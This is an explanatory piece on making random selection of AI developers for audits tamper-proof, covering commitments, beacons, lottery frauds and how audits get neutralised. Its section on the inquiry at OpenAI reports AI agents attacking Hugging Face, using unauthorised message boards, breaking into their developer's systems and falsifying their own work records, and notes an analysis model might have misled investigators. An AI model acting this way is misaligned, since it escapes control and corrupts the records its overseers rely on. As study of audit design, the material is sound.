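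Eastlake recommends three or four sources, with a major lottery last. If the last event were easier to manipulate, someone could use the earlier results to calculate which outcomes would favour them, then influence the event to produce one of those. Using many more sources mainly makes a delay or cancellation more likely.

A draw among AI developers needs very little randomness. Randomness is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss supplies one. Choosing four developers from ten has 210 possible outcomes, which takes just under 8 bits. Assigning evaluators as well, which can be done in 120 ways, raises the total to just under 15 bits. The five main numbers in a Powerball draw supply about 24 bits, according to *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2024), a draft update of the NomCom selection procedure that expired without replacing it.

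One lottery would therefore be random enough, but adding a second from another country would make cheating harder. Eastlake argues that anyone able to rig a lottery would do it to win the jackpot, not to get people onto a committee. That argument is weaker for AI audits, since a developer might gain more from avoiding an audit than from winning a jackpot.

### Committing to a number before revealing it

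Developers who distrust outside events can produce the seed together. If each announced a number and the total decided the result, the last developer to announce would control the result. A commitment prevents this by making everyone fix their number before seeing anyone else's.

Suppose developer A chooses 417. It writes down its name, the number and a long string of random characters, hashes the whole text and publishes the resulting code. Once everyone has published a code, they all reveal their texts, and anyone can hash these again to check that nobody changed their number. Without the random characters, a rival could hash A's name with each of the 1,000 three-digit numbers and see which one matched. The name stops a rival from copying A's code and later repeating A's text as its own.

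The organiser adds the numbers and keeps the last three digits of the total. If A, B and C reveal 417, 802 and 655, the total is 1,874 and the seed is 874. As with Tukey's coins, one honest participant is enough to make the result random. If A's number is random and secret, every seed from 000 to 999 is equally likely whatever B and C choose. The participants could fix the result only if all of them conspired, so it makes sense to include evaluators and consumer groups as well as developers.

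Commitments need a strong hash function. RFC 3797 uses MD5, an old function for which researchers can construct two texts with the same code. This matters little when lotteries supply the text, but a developer that chose its own text might prepare two numbers with the same code and reveal whichever suited it. Eastlake's 2024 draft would have switched to the stronger SHA-256, but the IETF was still using MD5 in July 2026.

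Calandrino and colleagues propose a paper-based version. Each participant takes five ten-sided dice home, rolls them ten times, writes down the 50 digits and seals the sheet in an envelope, which goes into a transparent locked box. Officials later open the envelopes in front of observers and enter the digits into a computer, which combines them into a seed. Nobody has to trust the computer, because anyone can repeat the calculation. Participants may bring their own dice, and there are enough rolls that even very biased dice would produce enough randomness.

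The box of envelopes needs protecting because someone who opened the other envelopes early could try different sheets until one gave the result they wanted, and then submit it. Reading the sheets early doesn't help if all the participants publish a hash of their sheet before anyone hands in an envelope.

Eastlake's draft also uses commitments to deal with people who decline after the draw. If the full order of names is public, a selected volunteer who declines in effect gives the seat to a known person. An evaluator assigned to a developer could do the same, perhaps for money. The draft therefore lets the organiser choose a secret number before the draw, hash it about 20 times in a row, and publish only the last code. If someone drops out, the organiser releases the code before the published one, which anyone can check by hashing it once, and combines it with the lottery results to draw a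 replacement. The organiser can't change these codes but knows them, so a corrupt organiser could still warn a friend who the replacement would be.

### When the last developer stays silent

A commitment fixes a developer's number but does not force the developer to reveal it. Suppose four of ten developers will get an audit, and the rules require a fresh draw if anyone fails to reveal. A waits until the other nine have revealed their numbers and then works out the result in private. If the draw has spared A, which happens 60% of the time, A reveals its number. If not, it blames a server failure and gets a second draw, which spares it 60% of the time. A's chance of escape is then

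0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.84.

This trick cuts A's chance of an audit from 40% to 16% and raises each of the other nine developers' chances to about 43%. If evaluators find a fault half the time, the penalty needed to deter A rises from 5 times the gain to 12.5 times. The same calculation applies to an official who can void one roll of the dice or choose between two readings of a badly worded announcement.

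If the draw is finished without the missing number, A can still compare the result that includes its number with the one that leaves it out, so it has the same 84% chance of escape. If A and B cooperate and both hold back their numbers until the end, they can choose among four results, and the chance that A escapes in at least one of them rises to 97%.

Mamageishvili and Schlegel would exclude anyone who fails to reveal. This works if the draw hands out something people want, such as school places, but A wants to be excluded from an audit draw. An audit draw would instead have to automatically audit any developer that stays silent. A could then no longer avoid an audit by staying silent. But if the draw was about to select A anyway, staying silent would leave it no worse off and might change who got the other three slots, perhaps sparing an ally.

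Another remedy is a deposit that participants lose if they fail to reveal. Ferreira, Zúquete and Bartolomeu (2026), in *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems*, point out that this works only if the deposit is worth more than what a participant could gain by manipulating the draw. The deposit would have to be very large for a developer that expects to earn $20 million from a fault that an audit might find.

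Their own solution is to add a random value that nobody knows until the deadline for revealing numbers has passed. They run the lottery on a blockchain, a shared public record that grows in blocks, and use the hash of a block that does not yet exist when participants decide whether to reveal. If a participant stays silent, the program uses their published code instead of their number, so the draw always finishes. In 10,000 test lotteries with five participants, the wins were spread as evenly as chance would predict. The test included no cheats, so it shows only that the calculation works when everyone follows the rules.

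Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that whoever produces the blocks could leave out some of the revealed numbers or try to influence the final hash. They also argue that participants can't know in advance who will reveal last. This protects an AI draw less well, because A can count nine reveals and know that it is last. The draw relies on the future value for protection, and that value doesn't have to come from a blockchain. A national lottery held an hour after the deadline would serve the same purpose.

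A more technical remedy is a delay function, which turns the revealed numbers into a seed through a long calculation. Its steps must run one after another, so using more computers does not speed it up. If participants have ten minutes to reveal their numbers and the calculation takes at least an hour, A can't find out the result before the deadline. A *verifiable* delay function also produces a short proof, so outsiders can check the answer without repeating the calculation. The organiser has to be sure that no participant can do the calculation much faster than everyone else, which is difficult when some of them design their own chips.

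Paper envelopes avoid the problem more simply, because A cannot withhold a sheet that is already in the locked box. A blank or unreadable sheet could count as all zeros, since A had to hand it in before knowing anyone else's digits.

### Beacons

A beacon is a public service that issues fresh random numbers at set times. An organiser could announce that the seed will be the first number issued after noon on March 1, and would then not need to find a suitable lottery or collect numbers from the participants.

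The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a beacon that publishes a new 512-bit number every minute. A digital signature shows that each number came from the institute, and a hash links it to earlier numbers so that the institute can't change an old one without being detected. These features don't prove that the number was random. Someone with enough control over the equipment might see a number before publication or replace it with one they prefer. Developers outside the United States might also object to a seed from the US government, particularly if the same government decides who gets an audit.

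Drand spreads this trust over a group of companies, universities and other organisations. Each member holds a share of a secret key and uses it to sign the number of the current round. Once enough members have signed, anyone can combine their partial signatures into a complete one, and the hash of that signature is the random number. Only one valid signature exists for each round, so a member that refuses to sign can't change the result. This solves the last-revealer problem as long as enough members take part.

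A large enough group of dishonest drand members could work out every future number and tell a corrupt official how to order the list of developers before it became final. The organiser can guard against this by combining drand's number with dice rolls or a lottery draw, so that knowing drand's number in advance is not enough to predict the result.

### Developers that could attack the mathematics

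On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Both companies are moving their own systems to newer standards by mid-2027. The research will probably continue. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) says that the National Security Agency reportedly asked the companies to suspend it, but that their statement appears to confirm they are still running tests.

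Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks. One significantly weakens HAWK, a new signature scheme, and the other improves on previous attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

The companies have not linked any of this to lotteries, but it seems reasonable to infer that the developers in an audit draw may be among those best able to attack its mathematics. They might also know about a weakness months before the organiser does.

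Some parts of a draw are probably more exposed than others. Both beacons rely on types of signature that the newer standards are meant to replace, and many verifiable delay functions depend on related mathematics. Hash functions are likely to be safer. OpenAI and Anthropic say that the newer standards are unaffected, and one of these is a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions. This is only indirect evidence that hash-based commitments are safer, because the scheme does not depend on all the properties that a commitment needs.

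The risk is a good reason to combine physical and digital sources. For a draw among ten developers, the organiser could first freeze the list, then collect dice rolls in sealed envelopes from developers, evaluators and outside groups, each with a published hash. Officials would open all the envelopes on a Saturday afternoon. That evening, two national lotteries in different countries would supply the last numbers, and anyone could combine them with the dice rolls using SHA-256.

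The lotteries come last because rigging two of them in one evening is much harder than losing an envelope. A developer that had secretly broken SHA-256 would gain little, because it would have to hand in its dice rolls before it knew the lottery numbers. The organiser could also add a beacon's number to the mix, but the draw would not depend on it.

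## What witnesses to a draw can and cannot verify

A seed that nobody can steer doesn't help if the organiser ignores it, so organisers have traditionally held the draw in front of witnesses. But witnesses can confirm only what they see, and most ways of rigging a draw happen before they arrive or after they leave. They can verify much more if they can also recompute the result from a list, a rule and a seed that the organiser could not have changed.

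Renaissance Florence filled public offices by lot, but Mamageishvili and Schlegel note that bribery became so common that the offices were in effect sold. They also point out that a fixed rule is easy to audit because anyone can repeat its steps. But repeating a lottery just gives another random result.

### Cheating with an innocent explanation

*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies auctioneers who break their own rules. The auctioneer deals with each bidder privately, as if by telephone. Each bidder knows only whether they won, what they paid and what the auctioneer told them.

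In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the top bid is $100 and the next is $60. The auctioneer can charge the winner $99 and claim that somebody bid that much. The winner can't tell, because a rival might really have bid $99. Akbarpour and Li call a departure from the rules "safe" if what each bidder sees always has an innocent explanation. A procedure is credible if no safe departure earns the auctioneer more than following the rules. A sealed auction in which the winner pays their own bid is credible, because the winner would notice any overcharge.

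Akbarpour and Li extend the definition to procedures that involve chance. A departure is then safe if an honest run could have produced what each participant saw. Almost any departure meets this test in a lottery held in private. An honest draw of four developers from ten can produce any of 210 combinations, and 126 of them leave out developer A. An organiser who wants to spare A can announce one of those 126. A private lottery is therefore credible only if the organiser doesn't care who gets an audit.

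They also show that an organiser cannot make a procedure credible by adding randomness, since randomness only adds innocent explanations for a result the organiser may have rigged. By this standard, a published rotation is better than a lottery held in private, because if everyone knows that D follows C, an organiser who skips D has to explain why.

When the inputs to a draw are public, the organiser cannot pass off an altered result as chance. Akbarpour and Li note that if all bidders announced their bids publicly and simultaneously, the auctioneer could not cheat. Similarly, if the list, the rule and the seed of an audit draw are public, only one of the 210 combinations is correct, and one developer with a laptop can check whether the organiser announced it.

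### How many people must compare notes

Participants may be able to detect a departure from the rules together even if none of them could detect it alone. *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2023) defines an "auditability index" as the smallest number of participants who can always expose a departure, whatever it is, by pooling what they know.

Grigoryan and Möller's *Auditability in School Choice* compares ways of allocating school places. If applicants choose schools in a known order, information from two applicants is enough to prove an error. One missed a school she wanted, and the other got into it despite being lower in the order. Many American cities instead use deferred acceptance, in which schools hold places provisionally while rejected applicants try their next choice. Under this method, some errors stay hidden unless every applicant shares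 their information. A checker who sees a random half of the records has about a one in four chance of catching an error that two applicants can prove, and no chance of proving one that requires every record.

School admissions also show that a sound rule can be carried out wrongly. Grigoryan and Möller cite an inspector's audit in Chicago that nearly 6,900 of more than 18,200 elementary admissions failed. Lost paperwork may explain some of the failures, but some principals had favoured the children of staff. In Boston in 2020, a student's tutor discovered an error that the district's own checks had missed and that had stopped many students from applying to selective schools.

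In an audit draw, a low index can be misleading. Suppose the organiser privately gives each developer a random number and promises to audit the four with the lowest. The organiser then skips A, which has the second-lowest number, and audits D, which has the fifth-lowest. Two participants are enough to prove this, since A and D could compare numbers. But A has a reason to keep quiet because it avoided an audit, and the other nine can't prove anything without A's number, which might have been higher than D's. The organiser therefore has to publish all the numbers.

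Private notices also make it easy to drop an audit. If the organiser notifies three developers instead of four, seven developers that received no notice would have to share that fact with one another to prove that an audit was dropped.

### What happens out of sight

*BlockLot* (Jo and Park, 2019) lists four things a dishonest organiser can alter: the information about the event, the seed, the algorithm and the result. An audience might miss a change to any of them.

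Witnesses who see only the winning balls drawn can't tell whether developer A's ball was left out of the bowl or developer D had two. Grumbach and Riemann (2017), in *Distributed Random Process for a large-scale Peer-to-Peer Lottery*, describe a simple check from paper lotteries. After drawing the winning tickets, the organiser draws all the others so that the losers can see that theirs were in the urn. With ten developers, this would take about a minute. It works for people in the room, but remote viewers still have to trust those who handled the tickets.

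Equipment is harder to check by eye. A weighted ball looks like any other, and a program with a hidden instruction produces a list of names that looks like a fair program's.

The organiser may also choose the selection rule after seeing the seed. If nobody has said beforehand whether the list is ordered by name or size, or whether counting starts at zero or one, a corrupt organiser can try each version and announce one that spares A.

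The simplest fraud is to draw several times and keep the best result. Grumbach and Riemann warn that without public supervision, an organiser can repeat a draw until the desired result comes up. Four slots among ten developers give A a 0.4 chance of selection, so three secret tries fail to spare A only if all three select it:

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936.

A's real chance of an audit is therefore about 6%. The table shows how quickly extra tries help an organiser with other aims.

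| Secret tries | A escapes | A and B both escape | Rival D gets an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 33% | 40% |
| 2 | 84% | 56% | 64% |
| 3 | 94% | 70% | 78% |
| 5 | 99% | 87% | 92% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 98% | 99% |

An organiser who wants one exact set of four developers needs to try about 630 seeds for a 95% chance of finding one that selects them, which a computer can do in well under a second. The organiser can then bring that seed to the ceremony and enter it in front of the cameras, and the audience would see a correct calculation.

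Three tries also make A much harder to deter. If evaluators find a fault half the time, the penalty needed rises from 5 times the gain to about 31 times. The other developers would hardly notice, since their chance of being drawn rises only from 40% to 44%.

### The Pennsylvania Lottery, 1980

On April 24, 1980, six million Pennsylvanians watched their state lottery draw its Daily Number, 666, on television, according to TribLIVE's *666 an infamous mark of state lottery fix in 1980*. Three machines each blew air through ten ping-pong balls numbered 0 to 9. Violet Lowery, an elderly member of the public, opened the machines so that one ball could rise from each, while Edward Plevel, a lottery official, supervised her.

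Plevel had fixed the draw with the programme's announcer, Nick Perry. An accomplice had injected white latex paint into replicas of every ball except the 4s and 6s, making the replicas too heavy to rise. This left eight possible numbers instead of 1,000. A $1 ticket on each cost $8 in total, and the winning ticket paid $500. The group held tickets worth about $1.2 million, out of a record payout of $3.5 million.

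The lottery had safeguards. The station kept the machines and balls in a room that took two keys to open, but TribLIVE reports that Perry had one key and Plevel the other. The Hustle's *The local TV star who rigged the lottery* adds that an independent laboratory routinely examined the balls, and that the public witness normally took part in a practice draw at 6:30. On the day of the rigged draw, Lowery stayed in a waiting room until 6:55 while a stagehand swapped the balls. With a fair set, one draw in 125 contains only 4s and 6s, so a couple of practice draws might have exposed the fraud.

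Security had been slipping for some time. The Christian Science Monitor's *Most state lotteries are clean, but some corruption is seeping in* reports that staff left the machines unattended for up to 15 minutes at a time. Butler Eagle's *Lottery scandal brought down beloved TV personality* reports that a grand jury found Perry had often set up the balls himself, although this was someone else's job.

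Lowery was honest, and she saw no more than the viewers did. According to PSP-HEMC, the state police museum, tapes of the broadcast later showed that only the 4s and 6s were light enough to enter the tubes, but nobody watching live knew to look for this. Drawing the leftover balls would probably have exposed the fraud immediately, because once the 4 and the 6 had left a machine, no other ball would have risen.

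Illegal bookmakers, who used the state's number for their own games, raised the alarm. The group had bet with them too, and most refused to pay. Rumours of a fix spread. Then, the Butler Eagle recounts, a bar owner told investigators about customers who had bought tickets by the hundred, all on 4s and 6s, and had used the phone. Their call had gone to the announcer's booth. Neither the bookmakers nor the bar owner had learned anything from watching the draw.

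Pennsylvania's later precautions cover more of what happens off camera. By 2010, staff weighed the balls every evening, sealed them after use, and ran 12 test draws before the official one and three after it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lottery* (2010). The three tests after the draw are useful because a cheat who swapped the balls just before the broadcast would have to swap them back immediately afterwards. Pennsylvania Lottery's *Witnesses Sought for PA Lottery Drawing Show* describes two independent accountants who monitor the officials.

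Test draws create a risk in an audit lottery because they would give the organiser 16 results to choose from, unless someone had announced beforehand which one counted.

### Hot Lotto, 2010

Eddie Tipton was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for many American states. According to The Gazette, his job included writing the software that picked numbers for games in 37 state and territorial lotteries, and he added hidden code that let him predict the winning numbers on certain dates under certain conditions. On December 29, 2010, a ticket sold in Iowa won a Hot Lotto jackpot of $16.5 million.

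At Tipton's trial in 2015, prosecutors alleged that he had slowed the cameras in the computer room to one second of recording per minute and then loaded a program from a USB stick, according to *How lottery insider allegedly fixed jackpots* (2015). Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* reports that they later learned this theory might be wrong. An insider who rigs the number generator while writing it doesn't need to break into the room where it runs, and even perfect camera footage would show a computer working normally.

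The fraud was discovered because the winners had trouble collecting the money. GGB News' *Supreme court overturns rigging conviction* reports that lawyers for a trust in Belize presented the ticket hours before the one-year deadline but would not say who had bought it. The Iowa Lottery refused to pay and asked for a criminal investigation, which made no progress until investigators released a shop's security video in 2014. Colleagues recognised the buyer as Tipton.

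By then, much of the evidence was gone. Both computers used for the draw had been wiped, according to Courthouse News. A court pointed instead to circumstantial evidence, such as the two sets of hand-picked numbers, one for each computer that might produce the result. In 2017 Iowa's Supreme Court dismissed the tampering charge because the state had brought it too late, but Tipton confessed that year to rigging draws in five states and received a 25-year sentence.

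In 2008, the association's executive director, Charles Strutt, told TribLIVE that the Pennsylvania case had led lotteries to stop using ping-pong balls for large jackpots, and that his staff tried to think of ways to cheat before anyone else did. According to prosecutors, Tipton and his associates had been buying and claiming winning tickets since 2005.

An audit draw can be much easier to check than Hot Lotto was. If the seed comes from an outside source and the program only turns it into names, anyone can write a second program and compare the results. If the original code ignored the seed on certain dates, the two lists of names would differ the first time it did so.

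### The visa draw of 2011

In May 2011 the US State Department published the results of its diversity visa lottery, which offers about 50,000 immigrant visas a year to people from countries that send few migrants to the United States. Less than two weeks later, it annulled the results because a programming fault had caused more than 90% of the winners to come from the first two days of a 30-day registration period. About 22,000 people had already learned that they had been selected. The department held a new draw and published the results in July.

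No outsiders had watched the original draw. Each of the nearly 15 million entrants could look up only their own result, and either result would have been consistent with a fair draw. To see the pattern, someone had to compare the winners' registration dates with everyone else's. The department had that information and announced the fault itself.

This was an error, not fraud, but a corrupt organiser could use a similar error as an excuse to cancel an unwelcome result. Being able to redraw once would raise A's chance of escape from 60% to 84%. Outsiders would struggle to tell a real fault from an invented one.

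If the seed and rule are public, a programming fault doesn't require a new draw. Only one result can be correct, so the organiser fixes the program and runs it again with the same seed. Some developers who thought they had escaped an audit may then be selected.

### What to publish, and in what order

The order of publication matters because anything the organiser can still change after learning the seed gives them another try. An organiser of an AI audit draw could proceed as follows, completing the first two steps before the seed exists:

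1. **Publish the list and the rule.** This includes the final order of the developers, their odds, the number of slots and the exact calculation, with a worked example that uses an invented seed. Outsiders save copies, so that they can prove any later change.
2. **Name the date and the source of the seed.** Yang recommends announcing a future period and a source that nobody controls, or one that would cost more to rig than the prize is worth. The announcement should also say what happens if the event is late or cancelled.
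3. **Allow one draw only.** The organiser gives the draw a public number and holds any tests beforehand with seeds that cannot count. If someone finds a mistake in the calculation, the organiser repeats the calculation but keeps the seed.
4. **Let anyone recompute the result.** At least two outside groups should write their own programs from the published rule, because a copy of the official program would also copy any hidden code.
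5. **Invite witnesses with opposed interests.** They check any physical equipment, record the seed as it appears and compare the announced names with their own calculations.

Having witnesses with opposed interests matters more than having a large audience. In Pennsylvania, the official guarding the balls was part of the fraud, and the bookmakers who stood to lose money were not in the studio. Developers B and C have some reason to catch an organiser who spares their competitor A, but sparing A barely changes their own odds. All ten developers might also be happy with a draw that quietly left out an audit slot. The witnesses should therefore also include people who want the audits to happen, such as consumer groups, evaluators and journalists. Brazil's public draws had a similar mix.

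Witnesses who rerun the draw correctly can verify that the published inputs produce the announced names, but not that the list of developers is complete or that the odds are sensible. They can question both before the draw, but only if the organiser gives them time.

The source of the seed also needs checking. Both frauds took place in official state lotteries, the kind of draw an audit organiser might use for a seed. A developer that had bribed someone like Tipton could know the numbers in advance, which is another reason to freeze the list first and mix in dice rolls from several parties.

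### When names or dates must stay secret

Some audits need secrecy, either because a developer may fear that customers will take its selection as a sign of guilt or because a surprise visit works only if the developer doesn't know the date. The organiser can still make part of the draw public and prove the rest later.

To hide the names, the organiser can publish the list as ten numbered lines, each a commitment to one developer's name and some random characters. The organiser gives each developer only the characters for its own line. The public draw might select lines 2, 5, 6 and 9. Anyone can check those numbers, and each developer can check that its own line commits to its name. If the organiser audits developer D although the draw did not select D's line, D can prove the breach by revealing only the name and characters behind that line. Grigoryan and Möller consider a procedure worse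 the more private information it takes to prove a breach, and here it takes little.

A corrupt organiser could replace A with an invented company and still have a list of ten lines. A would stay silent, and the other nine developers would find their own lines correct. Only opening every line would reveal the substitution, so the rules should set a date for this soon after the audits end. Until then, the public cannot tell whether all ten developers were in the draw.

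Secret dates need a different method, because the developer must not know the result. Suppose B will receive a visit in one of the next 26 weeks. The organiser picks a secret number from 1 to 26, say 19, and publishes a commitment to it. A public draw then produces another number from the same range, say 11. The organiser adds the two numbers and subtracts 26 if the total is more than 26, so a total of 30 gives week 4. B knows the 11 but not the 19, so every week still looks equally likely to B. After the visit, the organiser reveals the 19, and anyone can check that it matches the commitment and that the team arrived in the right week.

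To draw many dates at once, an organiser could use a method that Grumbach and Riemann describe from an earlier online lottery. The organiser computes the result from public inputs with a secret key. Nobody else can compute it in advance, but once the organiser publishes it, anyone can check it with the matching public key. The organiser has to publish the public key before the seed exists. Otherwise they could try different keys until A got a convenient week.

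Both methods prove afterwards that nobody chose the date, but neither stops the organiser from telling B in advance. Splitting the secret among three bodies, such as a court, a consumer group and the audit office, reduces this risk. Each could commit to a secret number, and they would combine the numbers only a few days before the visit, when the evaluators need to know where to go. Nobody could warn B earlier unless all three colluded. Each body should leave a sealed copy of its number with a notary, because one that disliked the likely result could otherwise claim to have lost its number and force a new draw.

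## Protecting the audit after the draw

After an honest draw selects a developer and assigns it a competent team, someone must still notify the developer, agree a date, give the evaluators access to its systems, publish the findings and act on them. A developer that could not influence the draw can try to influence any of these steps, and a corrupt official or evaluator can help.

An audit is neutralised if it goes ahead, at least on paper, but has no real chance of exposing a fault. The table lists ten stages of execution for D, with one way to neutralise the audit at each.

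| Stage | How the audit could lose its content | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An official leaks the secret week or topic to D | A log of who knew and when, and a burst of deleted or altered files at D just before the visit |
| Start date | D postpones until it has replaced the model in question | A public register of postponements |
| Access | D hands over hand-picked records and calls them complete | The evaluators' written requests, with the date and content of each reply |
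| Scope | An official drops the questions that D would answer badly | The first draft of the scope, next to the signed version |
| Staffing | The evaluator sends beginners, or D vetoes the one expert | Names, experience, days on site and vetoes |
| Testing | D supplies a better-behaved model than the one it uses | A hash of the tested model, to compare with the one in use |
| Drafting | The evaluator softens a finding to stay on good terms | Every dated draft, with D's comments |
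| Redaction | D cuts an embarrassing finding as a trade secret | A full copy held elsewhere, and a reason for each cut |
| Publication | An official sits on the report until it is out of date | The delivery date, next to the publication date |
| Penalty | The regulator accepts a vague promise and closes the file | A written decision on each finding, with a date for checking the repair |

If each of an audit's ten stages has an independent 7% chance of failing, about half of all audits will fail at some stage (1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 52%).

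### What neutralised audits do to deterrence

The deterrence condition now needs another factor. A developer will avoid a fault if

odds × share of audits left intact × chance that an intact audit finds the fault × penalty > gain from the fault.

With selection odds of 0.4 and a detection chance of 0.5, the penalty had to exceed five times the gain. If half of the selected audits are neutralised, it must exceed ten times the gain, even if the draw is fair. To offset this by raising the odds alone, the organiser would need eight slots per round instead of four.

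This calculation assumes that audits are neutralised by chance. If D can bribe an official to neutralise its audit, a bigger penalty may not help at all. Suppose the penalty is $120 million. Once the draw has selected D, an honest audit would cost it $60 million on average, so D would rather pay a $10 million bribe. Before the draw, the expected cost of cheating is therefore 0.4 × $10 million = $4 million, against a gain of $20 million. The bribe would have to cost more than $50 million to deter D. Because D pays only if it is selected, bribing an official after the draw is cheaper on average than buying an exemption in advance at the same price.

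More audits could therefore simply mean more bribes.

### Village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested whether audits still reduce theft when the auditors may be corrupt. He studied 608 villages in East and Central Java, each about to surface a dirt road under a national programme funded by a World Bank loan. A typical village received about $8,800 for its project.

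Each project normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the government's development audit agency. Olken raised this to essentially 100% in 283 villages and left it unchanged in the other 325. The 283 villages learned of the change after receiving their allocations but before construction began. He randomised whole subdistricts because officials who heard that auditors were coming to a neighbouring village might have expected a visit too. Auditors visited one village in each selected subdistrict during construction to show that the threat was real, and all 283 villages after the roads were finished.

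Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. His own engineers dug ten holes at random places in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken counted the difference between the road's estimated cost and the spending in the village's accounts as missing. Because some material always blows away or sinks, the team also built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

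Missing spending on the main items in the road was 27.7% in the ordinary villages and 19.2% in the audited ones. The difference of 8.5 percentage points is just short of significance at the usual 5% level, and it falls to 4.8 points in one version of the analysis. With smaller works such as culverts included, the reduction is about nine points and is significant. Villages visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for a visit, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors corrected.

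The auditors' scores for both the roads and the paperwork partly agreed with the engineers' scores, so Olken concludes that the auditors were not completely corrupt. Better paperwork was also associated with less missing money, but higher road scores from the auditors were not. This suggests that the auditors learned more about theft from the paperwork than from inspecting the roads.

Even when an audit was guaranteed, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure. For example, 38% of villages had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and 17% had missing receipts. Such findings rarely prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted anyway. Embarrassment was the more realistic penalty, because the auditors read their results aloud at an open village meeting. The audits worked best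 where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that missing spending in those villages fell to about 6%.

Some of the corruption probably changed form. The auditors did not check who had been hired, and in audited villages relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, while relatives of village officials were eight points more likely. These are large increases, since only 30% of households had anyone working on the road for pay. Olken finds some evidence of favouritism, though officials might have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

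The experiment is encouraging because audits helped in Indonesia without the country first having to eliminate corruption among its auditors. The result applies only loosely to AI. A large developer has billions of dollars with which to tempt an auditor, far more than the few thousand a village head had. A developer can also change an AI system before auditors test it, which is harder to do with a finished road.

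### The inquiry at OpenAI

The outside inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents left an unusually detailed record of how an audit was carried out at an AI developer. OpenAI invited the investigators, so there was no draw, and nobody has alleged bribery. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much an audit can miss even when the developer cooperates.

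The three researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but both matters were out of scope. The investigation also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for repairing them.

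The researchers were due to spend two days on site. They began with about 80 records of agents' work that OpenAI had selected, and asked for more. They received about 200 more, along with the full contents of the agents' main message board, which arrived late on the last day. On a second visit, they took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Most of those agents were missing from the researchers' records. OpenAI repeated the check and found that the records covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

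OpenAI then invited the team back a third time and supplied a much fuller set, which raised coverage above 90%. The researchers learned only on this visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. About 7% of the records contained falsifications, though all the ones the team found were small tests. A report written after the planned two days would not have included this. Like Olken's engineers, the researchers needed a random sample to find out what their hosts' selection left out.

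METR's team also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the team's analysis. That OpenAI model also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the team. Evaluators could avoid this conflict of interest by running an open-weight model on their own machines, though its analysis would probably be weaker.

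Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied which of these restrictions matter most. They simulated three kinds of audit, varying how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the internals for measuring whether a model treats two groups equally. But access to the internals was decisive for detecting a developer that had passed off the model's answer to a different input as the real one. Both results come from small models built for the study, so the exact trade-offs may differ for large ones. The rules of an audit lottery should set a minimum for each resource, because a developer could offer millions of free queries and still withhold the access to internals that would expose this kind of cheating.

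A developer that has seen the test questions can also train its model to do well on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that prevented this, in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini with prompts that Google never saw. Both sides approved the code, then the encrypted prompts and the model went into a sealed part of Google's hardware. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. The method does not get the results to anyone besides the tester and the developer. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and no safety score for Gemini became public.

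Evaluators also depend on staff who will talk to them. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will probably tell evaluators less.

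Olken also gave villagers anonymous comment forms, but these reduced missing spending only where schools handed them out. Elsewhere, village officials could steer the forms to their supporters. For the same reason, evaluators should choose their own interviewees and offer a confidential channel that the developer does not run.

### Who controls the report

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except the inquiry's general scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. Drafts went back and forth for over three weeks. METR says OpenAI cut nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

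The researchers also admit that they were somewhat cautious in drafting and redacting the report, because they knew a damaging one might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They stand by their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes similar caution in an earlier pilot with several companies. METR offered them a "silent exit", was slow to contest redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim, partly to keep good relations.

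METR deserves credit for disclosing this pressure. Compulsory audits assigned by lot would largely remove it. A public draw would also make it hard to abandon an audit quietly, because everyone would know which developers should have a report.

In October 2026 the evaluators were negotiating with the two largest developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as October 5 both companies wanted strict editorial control, though they had publicly promised the opposite the month before. They said they worried that trade secrets would reach rivals. One proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators as they worked, which would probably discourage employees from talking to them.

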